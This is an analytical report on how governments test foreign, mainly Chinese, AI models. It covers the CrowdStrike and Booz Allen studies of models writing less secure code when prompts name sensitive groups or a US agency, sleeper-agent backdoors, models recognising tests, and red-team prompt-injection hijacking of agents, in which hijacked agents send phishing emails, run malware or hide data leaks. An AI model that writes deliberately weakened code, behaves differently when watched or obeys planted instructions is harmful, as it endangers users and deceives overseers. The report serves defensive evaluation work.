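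Some of that improvement could be luck. If the earlier version also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower and the two versions were equally good, all three successes would come from the same version about one time in five. But UK AISI found the newer version stronger on its cyber tests generally, so a real improvement is more likely.

Further training can also make a test result out of date within months. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.2 completed none of the multi-stage attack scenarios, but GLM-5.3, launched two months later on the same base model, completed three. At the end of July 2026, DeepSeek updated its small V4 Flash model without changing the architecture, and the new version outperformed the larger V4 Pro on independent tests, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. CAISI had published its evaluation of V4 Pro less than three months earlier.

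Anyone can do this kind of training on an open-weight model without announcing it. Findings about safety can become outdated in the same way. In October 2026, UK AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The removal worked as a safeguard, but further training might undo it.

A model can perform better without any change to its weights if someone writes a better scaffold for it. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a success rate alone doesn't show how many more tasks a model could solve with more engineering. Transcripts can give some idea, since a model that keeps failing because it formats a command wrongly probably needs only a small fix, while one that never understands the target needs much more.

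For these reasons, a capability score for an open-weight model usually comes to understate what people can do with it. People can go back to the old weights and tools, so the best achievable performance shouldn't get worse. An exception is hacking known flaws, which becomes less useful as people install updates. Testers can limit the problem by recording the exact version, host and settings, as NAAIMES advises, and by repeating a few tests whenever a new version comes out.

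### What testers have agreed

NAAIMES began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members include the United States and the United Kingdom but not China. After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, the network published a list of its members' points of agreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

Most of the list is about planning and honest reporting. Evaluators should decide what they want to learn before they start, and state it in the report. They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, describe each evaluation separately, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. They should state how uncertain the results are and check them for faults, for example by reading transcripts. They should also decide whether to test a model at its best or as people would normally use it,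 and consider how it performs in different languages and cultures.

The network's first detailed guidance followed in July 2026. One of its recommendations is meant to keep testers from inflating scores by accident. If they keep adjusting the prompt until a model does well on a set of tasks, the final score partly reflects how well the prompt suits those tasks. NAAIMES therefore suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for adjustments and keeping the other 20–30% for the final score.

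A small benchmark is hard to split this way. If CAISI did so with ExploitBench, at most 12 flaws would be left for the final score, and a model that failed on all 12 could still have a true success rate of up to 26%. NAAIMES describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says the number of tasks in each set matters more.

The guidance covers tests that a computer can mark automatically, mainly tests of capability. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to defeat safeguards, measurements of how a model tends to behave, and studies of uplift. Governments rely on these for much of what they want to know about a rival's model, so much of the work on Chinese models still has no agreed international practice of this kind.

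The members also left several questions open in San Diego. They didn't agree on whether an evaluation should always start from a theory of how the ability could cause harm, or on how flexible report templates should be. They were unsure what to prioritize when money and staff are short, how to test a complete AI system instead of just the model inside it, and how much to publish.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises answers that three members have since proposed. France's institute recommends starting with the decision the test is meant to inform and asking which results would change it. Singapore's describes how to test whole systems in realistic settings. Canada's argues for publishing as much as possible about purpose and methods while withholding dangerous material, such as questions about weapons and details of jailbreaks.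 The network plans to work on agents next.

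## Testing a foreign model for hidden or conditional behaviour

A model can pass all the tests described so far and still behave differently for one kind of user. Testers usually describe a task in neutral terms, but a contractor might give the same model a standing instruction that it writes software for a US federal agency. If that instruction makes the model write weaker code, the earlier tests will have missed the problem.

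The user doesn't have to mention the agency. In Fox News' *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears*, the AI researcher Lennart Heim points out that coding agents read existing files, which often begin with a licence notice naming the owner. Once the weak code is in the agency's software, it stays there even if the contractor switches to another model.

### Backdoor, side effect or bad code

Suppose a Chinese model writes an insecure login page for an American agency. Someone may have deliberately trained it to do this as a backdoor. Training it to follow China's political rules may instead have unintentionally affected its code. Or the model may write insecure login pages for everyone.

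Developers can deliberately train backdoors into models. Heim cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared, such as a particular year, and then to write insecure code. Researchers call such models "sleeper agents".

The US security company CrowdStrike thinks a side effect is more likely in the case of DeepSeek-R1. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) notes that Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". It suggests, only as a plausible explanation, that a model trained to follow those values might learn to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things in general, and then behave badly in other ways when the words appear. Researchers call this kind of spillover emergent misalignment.

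The political content of the added words may also be irrelevant. *The Language of Security* (2026) notes that small changes in a prompt's wording can make a model's code less correct, and argues that they may affect its security too.

| Explanation | Who gets weaker code | What the flaws would look like | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate backdoor | Only users whose prompts contain the trigger | Working code with a weakness an attacker can use | Training examples that pair the trigger with the weakness |
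| Side effect of censorship training | Many politically sensitive groups | A mixture of faults, often alongside refusals | A smaller effect in a version without the political training |
| Sensitivity to wording | Users whose prompts contain almost any extra words | A mixture of faults | Similar changes for a restaurant or a football club |
| Poor quality | Everyone | The model's usual mistakes | The same rate of flaws whoever is asking |

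A careful saboteur would make the flaws look like ordinary mistakes, so the code alone can rarely show whether they were deliberate, though it can provide clues. When CrowdStrike told DeepSeek-R1 that it was working for a financial institution in Tibet, the model wrote payment code that exposed secret values. The code also wasn't valid PHP, the programming language CrowdStrike had asked for. That is some evidence against a deliberate backdoor, because someone planting one would want the code to run.

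### How paired prompts work

To find out whether the user's identity matters, testers give a model the same task with and without a description of who is asking. They run both versions many times, because a model's answers vary, and compare the averages:

effect of identity = average flaws with the description − average flaws without it

The test needs several controls. Adding a harmless description to the prompt, such as one of a football fan club, shows how much any added words affect the code. Running the same prompts on an American model shows whether the effect is limited to Chinese models. If the prompt describes a US agency, testers should also try a Chinese one, since a model might write worse code for governments in general. Whoever grades the code shouldn't know which description the prompt contained.

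Testers also have to say where they ran the model, because a copy on one host may not show behaviour that appears on another. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China to several models. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed consistently from those of a comparison group of mostly Western models, but those from a copy hosted by Amazon did not. The two copies' answers on US politics were nearly indistinguishable.

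Percentage changes can also mislead. If one model's average rises from 1 flaw to 2.3, it increases by 130%. If another's rises from 3 to 3.15, it increases by only 5%, but the second model's code still has more flaws. The percentage change is a clue to how a model treats different users, but the number of flaws matters more to someone deciding whether to use the code.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

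CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and combined them with 121 versions of the sentence that tells the model whom it is working for. It sent each combination to a downloaded copy of the model five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Another AI model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person graded 85 of the responses to check the AI grader, which identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

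DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt contained no trigger words, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the rounded figures give about 43%, or 8 percentage points.

Each version of the sentence produced 250 responses. The Tibet version produced 68 vulnerable ones, compared with about 48 at the normal rate of 19%. If that rate also comes from 250 responses, a gap this large could be luck. With 120 descriptions to compare, one or two would probably look at least this bad even if none had any real effect. The pattern across related subjects is better evidence. CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China), Uyghurs or Tibet. It also tested "based in the USA" but doesn't name that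 among the significant triggers.

A follow-up test used a longer prompt asking for a Uyghur community website. DeepSeek-R1 built a working site with a sign-up form, but the site never checked whether visitors had logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' data. The code had severe flaws every time the test was repeated. The model also made mistakes when building a football fan club's website, but they were far less serious.

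In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. These refusals are the clearest sign that political training affected the model. In some of those cases, it wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning and then refused in one line. CrowdStrike ran the weights without outside filters, so the refusals must have come from the model itself.

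*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* describes a failed attempt to repeat the main result. A researcher posting as gersonkroiz and a colleague tried several versions of the tasks and the grading instructions. They found no trigger that reliably made the code worse, even when they described the user's company as promoting Falun Gong ideology.

This failure to reproduce CrowdStrike's finding is only weak evidence against it. In one of the experiments, the grader rated 85% of DeepSeek-R1's code as vulnerable without any trigger, which left little room for a trigger to make it worse. The researchers also had no security background, and CrowdStrike had left out details they needed. But a finding that others can't reproduce from the published description is a poor basis for policy. CrowdStrike could make replication easier by releasing all its tasks and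 grading instructions.

### Booz Allen's test of five models

Booz Allen Hamilton, a large US government contractor, ran a similar study in May 2026. It tested Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for comparison. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), describes more than 2,800 trials in which the models wrote, checked or modified code. The tasks included building a complete web application and finding ten planted flaws in an existing one.

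For its main comparison, Booz Allen gave each model a coding task with no description of the user, and then with a sentence saying the model was writing code for a US federal agency. The second column below shows how much the vulnerability score changed. The third shows how often each model refused mock US government tasks on subjects sensitive in China, such as building an FBI tip line for Chinese whistleblowers.

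| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency | Refusals on sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

Booz Allen's results differ too much between models to support its general conclusion that Chinese models write more vulnerable code for the US government. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that code from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, got no worse when it was written for the US government. Kimi K2.5 also had the lowest overall vulnerability score of all five models, including the American one. A buyer who rejected models only for being Chinese would have excluded the best performer in this test.

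Qwen3-Coder's result is large enough to deserve a follow-up, but the published details don't show how reliable it is. The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* lists 3,389 runs, of which the company scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities. If those were spread evenly over five models and 27 descriptions of the user, each combination would have seven or eight scored responses. Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times, so the main comparison probably used more, but it gives neither the number nor a margin of error. An increase of 130% might stand out even in a small sample, but increases of 20% and 5% could easily be chance.

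Booz Allen says it couldn't score about 70% of the runs because the models refused. That is hard to reconcile with its own refusal rates, which average 35% even on the sensitive tasks. Missing runs can distort a comparison. If a model refuses easy tasks more often for one kind of user, the code left to score for that user will look worse.

The user descriptions Booz Allen gave Qwen3-Coder included a Chinese central government agency, a restaurant and a football fan club, but the published results don't include these comparisons. The most useful missing figure is the one for the Chinese agency. If Qwen3-Coder's code was equally weak for that agency, the cause would probably have nothing to do with hostility to the United States.

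Booz Allen published the design of a good control for its refusal tests. It paired requests about China with nearly identical ones about Russia. For example, one request was to build a tool to detect Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, and the other was to build a tool to detect its Russian counterpart, Cozy Bear. If a model refuses only the request about China, a general refusal to do security work for the US government can't be the explanation. The appendix reports that the Chinese models refused the Chinese version and accepted the Russian one "in all cases". That can't be right as worded, because DeepSeek V4 Pro refused only 8% of the sensitive tasks. The full results for each pair would show how selective each model was.

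Booz Allen also looked at the reasoning that some models write before they answer. In one run, MiniMax M2.5 wrote that its instructions prohibited help with military activities, quoted the rule, and then produced the code anyway, with more faults than usual. Booz Allen attributes the rule to the model's training, but it may have come from hidden instructions added by a host. A Booz Allen representative told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online, although the report also mentions locally hosted copies. Running the same prompt on downloaded weights would help settle where the rule came from.

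Booz Allen says it found no backdoors and has no proof that the flaws were deliberate. Heim considers the study credible but thinks the differences are probably small in practice, and he finds it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers planted these particular triggers. Lukasz Olejnik, a research fellow at King's College London, told Fox News that the evidence doesn't support general claims about Chinese models, and that a real government employee would be unlikely to mention the FBI in a coding request. Heim's example of the licence notice partly answers this second point, because an agent can pick up the agency's name without anyone typing it.

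Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells AI evaluation services and technology work to the government, and its report recommends banning Chinese models from government use and calls for advanced capabilities to evaluate foreign models. Its admission that it can't prove intent is more credible because proof would have helped its case. An independent team should repeat the Qwen3-Coder test before anyone relies on the 130% figure.

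### Searching for an unknown trigger

CrowdStrike and Booz Allen could guess which subjects might affect a Chinese model's behaviour because Beijing's political concerns are well known. Someone planting a backdoor would have no reason to choose such an obvious trigger, and could use a date, a file name or an odd phrase instead.

Testers cannot feasibly try every phrase that might trigger hidden behaviour. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases. At 1,000 tests a second, trying each one once would take about 32 years, and longer phrases would take far longer.

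Testing each possible trigger once wouldn't be enough if the trigger only makes flaws more likely. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rate of flawed responses from 19% to 27.2%, at the usual significance level, a tester needs about 410 responses with the trigger and another 410 without it. According to Booz Allen, most companies run each prompt only once when they test a model before buying it. Such a test would almost never reveal an effect of this size.

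A test that finds no hidden behaviour covers only the triggers, tasks and model version that the testers tried. Kimi K2.5's code didn't get worse when Booz Allen mentioned a US federal agency, but the model still refused about a third of the politically sensitive tasks. The main comparison didn't measure this difference in how the model behaved for some users.

A trigger could also be something present only in real use. If a backdoor activated in 2028, a tester in 2026 would miss it unless the test changed the date. The South China Morning Post reports that recent Chinese models have also become better at recognising tests. A model might therefore behave well because the prompt looks artificial. Testers can reduce this risk by using real code and ordinary requests, and by including the agency's name only where it would normally appear.

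Retraining exposed deliberately underperforming models in the British sandbagging experiment, but it is less useful for finding backdoors. The testers in that experiment knew which tasks to examine and could show the model a correct answer, whereas a backdoored model already answers correctly until the trigger appears.

Testers can also examine a model's internal activity. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the internal activity of two models to find patterns that only one of them has, without researchers having to specify in advance what to look for. The method found a pattern associated with support for the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. The researchers then measured how the pattern affected the models' answers to 30 neutrally worded questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square.

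This could help testers who have the weights decide which subjects to examine with paired prompts. But it is most likely to find behaviour that shows up in the text the researchers run through the models. A backdoor with a rare trigger may leave no visible pattern unless that text includes the trigger.

Researchers normally test a detection method by planting backdoors themselves and counting how many the method finds. A high success rate is good evidence that the method can find backdoors like those, but an intelligence service that had read the research could design a different kind.

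Since nobody can rule out an unknown trigger, an agency also has to check what the model produces. Booz Allen found that many of the flaws got past standard code review and security scanners but were exposed when its team tested the software's security. Such testing catches exploitable flaws whatever their cause, so an agency can fix them without first determining whether they were deliberate.

### What the House committees found

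The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned in the fifth finding of their joint November 2026 report that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in Chinese models' behaviour. The committees also concluded that the risks are increasing as the models become more capable.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), House committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive subjects. The committees also cite GLM-5.3's ability to build complete exploits and an estimate that removing most of its refusals cost $4,400.

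Only the research on insecure code bears on hidden behaviour, since ordinary tests detected GLM-5.3's exploit-building ability without difficulty.

Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls the report's treatment of these risks "a bit handwavy". He argues that any AI system may have security problems that are hard to detect, wherever it was made. That is true of accidental flaws, but the case for extra caution with Chinese models depends on whether Beijing could make a developer plant a deliberate one, which coding tests can't show.

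Uren is reassured by the precautions at DoorDash, a US food delivery company that uses Chinese models. The company treats everything the models write or propose to do as untrusted. It also checks each model file's cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. The hash can show that nobody has altered the file since publication, but it would not detect a backdoor trained into the original, so treating the model's output as untrusted is the more useful precaution against hidden behaviour.

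### Models under a new name

An agency may be using a Chinese model without knowing it, because companies can retrain an open-weight model and release the result under another name. In March 2026, Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, released a model called Composer 2. It disclosed only later that it had built Composer 2 on a Kimi model, according to *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026). The House report says an independent developer had identified the underlying model first.

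Chinese models are common. Alibaba's Qwen was the largest model family on Hugging Face in March 2026, according to *Two Loops* (2026) by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China. DoorDash told the House committees that it had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models, and that replacing one built into a larger system could take up to six months.

A model trained on another model's answers can pick up its behaviour without containing any of its weights. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training a Llama model, from the American company Meta, on R1's answers. It showed much the same biases as R1, and often more extreme ones, so the triggers seem to have survived this process, known as distillation. But a different model distilled from DeepSeek contradicted the original about Uyghur detention camps, so distillation doesn't always pass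 on behaviour.

Composer 2's parent, Kimi K2.5, had the best vulnerability score in Booz Allen's test, but that result may not hold for Composer 2, because Anysphere's further training could have removed some of Kimi's behaviour or introduced new flaws. To find out, a tester would need to run the same paired prompts on both models.

The US government banned DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems in an order made public in October 2026, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. A ban on one developer's products is hard to enforce if contractors can use renamed versions without disclosing it. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the House committees recommend a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product. With such a list, testers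 would know which parent models to compare a model with and which known triggers to try first, though the list can't show whether the model has a backdoor.

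## Testing whether an adversary could subvert a government's own AI

A rival state may be able to interfere with an agency's AI just by sending it an email, even if the rival didn't build the model. The US Army's cyber command has AI agents that help run, defend and attack networks, and its commander said in October 2026 that people still check all the agents' work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Under Project Griffin, the Army also wants agents that detect intruders and act against them automatically. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes an Army official on the danger: "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed."

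Governments look for such weaknesses by having a red team imitate the adversary and attack the system first. In 2023 SCSP proposed a red team drawn from all the US intelligence agencies to study how the PRC might undermine the government's use of language models. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates those agencies' joint assessments, would have organised the team and reported to the White House and Congress by January 2024.

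### How an exercise runs

Suppose a defence ministry has an agent that reads suppliers' emails and drafts orders for spare parts. The ministry chooses the system to test and explains the system's mission, because ministry staff know which failures matter. For example, an email telling a stranger which units are short of parts could help an enemy, while a badly worded order is only a nuisance.

Testers should first run the agent with nobody attacking it. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), from the South Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes, looked for leaks of sensitive data in 12 realistic tasks in which users made only harmless requests. Without this baseline, a red team may attribute leaks to its attacks that would have happened anyway.

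Next, the intelligence agencies describe the adversary. They may know which suppliers a foreign service has already broken into, or how it usually approaches a target. They mostly know about methods that someone has already used, so the red team also has to invent new ones.

The test description should state what the attacker can access at the start. A stranger who can only email the agent is in a much weaker position than someone who controls a trusted supplier's account or can edit the agent's instructions. If the team tests all three cases, it should report the results for each separately.

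DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, runs a programme called SABER for attacking the AI in military vehicles and drones. The attackers begin with no passwords, model weights or backdoors planted for them, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). DARPA argues that laboratory studies show the most an attack could achieve, because they usually give attackers full access to the model and complete control over its inputs. According to DARPA's *SABER Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), testers will receive different amounts of information about the target, to show how much access matters.

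Many real attackers start from nothing, but a test team that does the same may spend weeks getting in and have little time left to find out what an intruder could do afterwards. Starting from nothing is also too strict a condition if the agency uses an open-weight model, because any adversary can download the weights and practise on them in private.

The team needs legal authority before it attacks anything. Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in the United States and Britain, and the ministry can only give permission for systems it controls, not for a cloud company's servers or a real supplier's mailbox. The rules of the exercise should also state what data the team may see, who can stop it and which staff know about it in advance. If the team uses AI agents as attackers, it should enforce the limits with network controls as well as instructions, since agents in UK AISI's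 July 2026 tests attacked a real software project.

The attack can begin with known methods, to give a baseline, and then move to new ones. Under SABER's plan, the team uses only existing tools in the first month, then tries newly developed ones in months three, six and nine.

Throughout the exercise, the team records everything the agent reads, writes and does with its tools, because the agent's own account isn't enough. Ahmad, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) point out that users tend to see only an agent's final response, so an attack can stay hidden from them. The spare-parts agent could send a list of shortages to a stranger and then correctly report that it had drafted the order. The team should therefore also record whether the ministry's staff noticed anything and how long it took them.

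Technical bodies such as CAISI contribute the measurement. They decide how many times to repeat each attack and what counts as success, and they estimate how uncertain the result is. Without them, an exercise can easily produce a few alarming examples but no estimate of how often they would recur.

Repairs often involve the software around the model. The ministry could stop the agent from emailing unknown addresses, or require a person to approve large orders. The team then repeats the ordinary tasks as well as the attacks, because a repair that blocks attacks may also stop the agent from doing its job, as it would if the agent ignored all email. The team also needs to design new attacks against the repair, as a real adversary would.

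### Where an attacker can get in

Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, thinks security work has focused too much on the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he lists other weak points, including sensors, data pipelines and communication links. For an agency that uses language models, the main points of attack are:

| Point of attack | What an adversary could try | What a red team can check |
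|---|---|---|
| Training data | Alter records that the agency will use to train or update a model | Whether anyone notices, and how much the model's behaviour changes |
| Model supply chain | Replace or modify a model, or the software it needs, before the agency installs it | Whether the agency's checks detect the change |
| Documents an agent reads | Hide instructions in an email, file or web page | How often the agent follows them |
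| Connected tools | Use the agent's permissions to reach data or other systems | How much damage a hijacked agent can do before someone stops it |
| People who rely on the output | Make the AI give staff a convincing wrong answer | How often staff catch the error |

Tampering with training data can be hard to detect by testing the finished model. In an example from DARPA, an attacker gets into the data store used to retrain a vehicle's vision system and alters the data. The retrained system fails in one kind of environment but still performs well on test ranges. This resembles a backdoor in a foreign model, except that the agency has trained the fault into its own system.

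Some attacks on training data might not affect a model's performance. SCSP warned that adversaries could insert private information or protected intellectual property into models so that US intelligence agencies would not be allowed to use them. A red team made up only of engineers might not think of this kind of attack.

An attacker can also combine several methods. SABER's rules allow the team to steal a model's weights by hacking and then use them to design a better attack on what the model sees. The team may not take over a vehicle's steering directly, because that would test ordinary computer security. This limit makes sense for a research programme on AI, but an adversary will use whichever method is easier, so an AI exercise can't replace a conventional security test. If the ministry's mailbox has a weak password, for example, an attacker can read the suppliers' emails without attacking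 the agent.

Human review is a common safeguard, and it needs testing too. Human teams at the Army's cyber command check their AI agents' work every day. The protection this gives depends on whether the reviewers see an agent's actions or only its summary, and on how much time they have. A red team can plant errors and count how many the reviewers find.

### How CAISI measures agent hijacking

Much of the published testing concerns the documents an AI agent reads. An agent usually receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one combined input, according to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It may therefore treat a sentence in a supplier's email as an instruction from its user.

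CAISI uses a private benchmark, HijackEval, to test whether an attacker can redirect an AI agent. The agent does an ordinary job for its user in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI hides an attack in this material and checks whether the agent carries out any part of the attacker's task. The main test pairs each of four attacker tasks with each of three routes (email, calendar events and documents), making 12 combinations.

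For each model and each combination, CAISI first tries 31 publicly available attacks on one set of scenarios. It then measures the most successful attack on a separate set. This imitates a real attacker, who would practise before choosing a method.

Using separate scenarios also keeps luck from inflating the score. Suppose each of the 31 attacks worked 10% of the time, and CAISI tried each on 20 scenarios. There would be about a 75% chance that at least one attack scored 25% or more by luck. If CAISI reported that score, the model would look more than twice as vulnerable as it was. On new scenarios, the same attack would average about 10%.

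CAISI also tests models against attacks that aren't public. An automated system develops attacks for each model by trying one candidate after another. CAISI tracks how often the best attack so far succeeds, which shows how much effort an attacker needs.

### The results for Chinese models

In September 2025, NIST reported that agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those based on leading US models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away users' login details.

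NIST's summary gives the ratio but not the rates behind it. If the ratio compares average rates, the US models' rate can't have been higher than about 8%, since 12 times 8.3% is 100%. The US and DeepSeek rates could have been 1% and 12%, or 8% and 96%. An agency might accept a 12% rate from DeepSeek for some low-risk work, but would be unlikely to accept 96%.

GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026, when CAISI found that none of the public attacks hijacked it. But developers can also read public attacks and train a model to resist them, so a perfect score could reflect either general resistance to hijacking or only training against those particular attacks.

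GLM-5.2 withstood more of the automated attacks than the other open-weight models CAISI tested, so it probably has some general resistance, but it gave way sooner than the closed-weight US models. This evidence is weaker than the result for public attacks, because CAISI used only one attacker task and one route, and ran the attack system only five times per model.

As in CAISI's safeguard tests, only the US models had filters on. An agency that hosted GLM-5.2 could add its own filters, but would then have to test the model and filters together.

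R1-0528 and GLM-5.2 come from different companies, and CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably more robust than other open-weight models of its time. The contrast between 2025 and 2026 therefore doesn't show that Chinese models in general have become safe from hijacking.

### Why fixed lists of attacks overstate security

A CAISI experiment published in January 2025 shows how much a test result can depend on the attackers' effort. CAISI tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AgentDojo, a public set of hijacking tests from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. The model had been among the most resistant on those tests, with the strongest existing attack hijacking it 11% of the time.

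Red-teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then wrote new attacks for the same model, developing them on a random selection of office tasks and testing them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. An agency that had relied on the earlier 11% figure would have badly underestimated its exposure to a determined attacker.

The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other settings, which simulate banking, travel booking and a workplace chat service. An adversary may therefore be able to attack an agency's system without knowing much about it, which makes secrecy a weak defence.

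Testing each attack only once can also understate the danger. CAISI took five attacker tasks with an average success rate of 57% and tried each attack 25 times, and 80% of the attacks succeeded at least once. If every attempt had had a 57% chance of success, nearly all the attacks would have worked at least once. The average must therefore combine attacks that failed almost every time with others that were close to certain to succeed.

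The average also doesn't show how much harm each attack would do. The mildest of the five tasks was to send a harmless email to a stranger. The most elaborate was to email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and send a ransom demand. This attack seldom worked, but an agency might still want to prevent it first. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious program was serious and often worked, and it can enable a conventional cyberattack.

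In a public competition run by Gray Swan, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that every model was hijacked at least once. That result alone is weak evidence about how secure the models are, because with an average of about 19,000 attempts per model, even a success rate of one in 10,000 would probably produce a hijacking. The models differed sharply in how often attacks succeeded, and the more capable ones weren't always more secure.

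Attacks that worked on the most resistant models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse wasn't true. A red team with little time may therefore benefit from collecting attacks on the most resistant models first. An adversary can also develop an attack on a commercial model and then use it against a government agent that runs on a weaker one.

These tests measure models in simulated tasks, so they can't show how safe a particular agency's system is. A model that can send money or change a network's settings could be a greater risk than a more easily hijacked one that can only read documents and draft text for someone to check.

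### What governments have published

A Pentagon exercise on the use of language models in military medicine found more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, according to Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* (2025). The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office sponsored the exercise, and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran it. Over 200 people, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, compared three popular models on summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. The office had held an earlier exercise, with cash rewards, in spring 2024.

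The 800 findings average about four per participant, and more people or more time would probably have produced more. The count isn't a failure rate, and it doesn't separate serious faults from trivial ones. Clinicians are well placed to spot a dangerous error in a medical summary, but they aren't trained to imitate a foreign intelligence service. The exercise is better evidence of how the models might fail in ordinary use than of how an adversary might subvert them.

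SABER comes closer to imitating an adversary. It covers systems that interpret sensor data, such as those a drone uses to recognise a target, but not generative AI. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry was already red-teaming language models but neglecting the older kinds of machine learning used on the battlefield.

The programme has three groups. Research teams supply attack methods and tools, existing projects provide the vehicles and drones, and a government team plans the exercises and carries out the attacks. In the first exercise, the government team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make drones fail their missions.

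Bastian's presentation to potential contractors, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), gives a formula for how effective the red team is:

R = 1 / (θP × P + θT × T + θC × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, converted to a common scale. The three θ values are weights that add up to one. R rises when an attack does more damage, takes less time or costs less.

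Suppose the vehicle averages 20 km/h normally and 8 km/h under attack, so P is 0.4. If T is 0.5, C is 0.3 and all three have equal weight, R is 2.5. DARPA wants R to be 20% above its starting level by the third experiment of each exercise, or 3.0 here. The team could reach that by slowing the vehicle to 4 km/h, or by leaving the speed at 8 km/h and reducing the time and cost of the attack by a quarter each. An agency deciding whether to use the vehicle would want to know which the team had done, so it needs P, T and C separately.

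The formula has another problem in the drone exercise, where the slides use the drones' mission failure rate as the measure of performance under attack, P. Taken literally, this definition would make P rise as the attack did more damage, so R would fall when the red team did well. The formula would work as intended with the success rate under attack instead.

DARPA's 2025 documents describe SABER's plans and contain no results. According to Bastian's slides, the Pentagon had no testing grounds for such work and no proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams, and "operational AI red-teaming does not exist". The Pentagon has well-established procedures for testing ordinary cybersecurity, and SABER is meant to extend them to AI.

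The National Security Agency (NSA) is responsible for connecting this kind of work to intelligence about adversaries. When it set up its AI Security Center in 2023, its director said the centre would draw on foreign intelligence and help develop evaluation methods, Breaking Defense reported. *Super Intelligence Security Center*, an NSA web page that uses the centre's new name, defines the centre's job as protecting AI from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing" but gives no test results. NSA has published advice with other agencies, including guidance on protecting AI data in May 2025 and on using AI in industrial control systems that December. These documents recommend precautions but do not show how well any government system resisted attack.

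President Trump ordered more testing in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the NSA, the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. It also called for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress funds it. The deadline passed by late October, but the memorandum allows for classified methods and requires publication only "where appropriate".

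The memorandum also mentions joint red-team exercises with private companies, mainly to protect the companies' most advanced technology from theft and other attacks. The exercises therefore wouldn't necessarily test the systems that agencies use. Companies can also decline to take part, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* notes.

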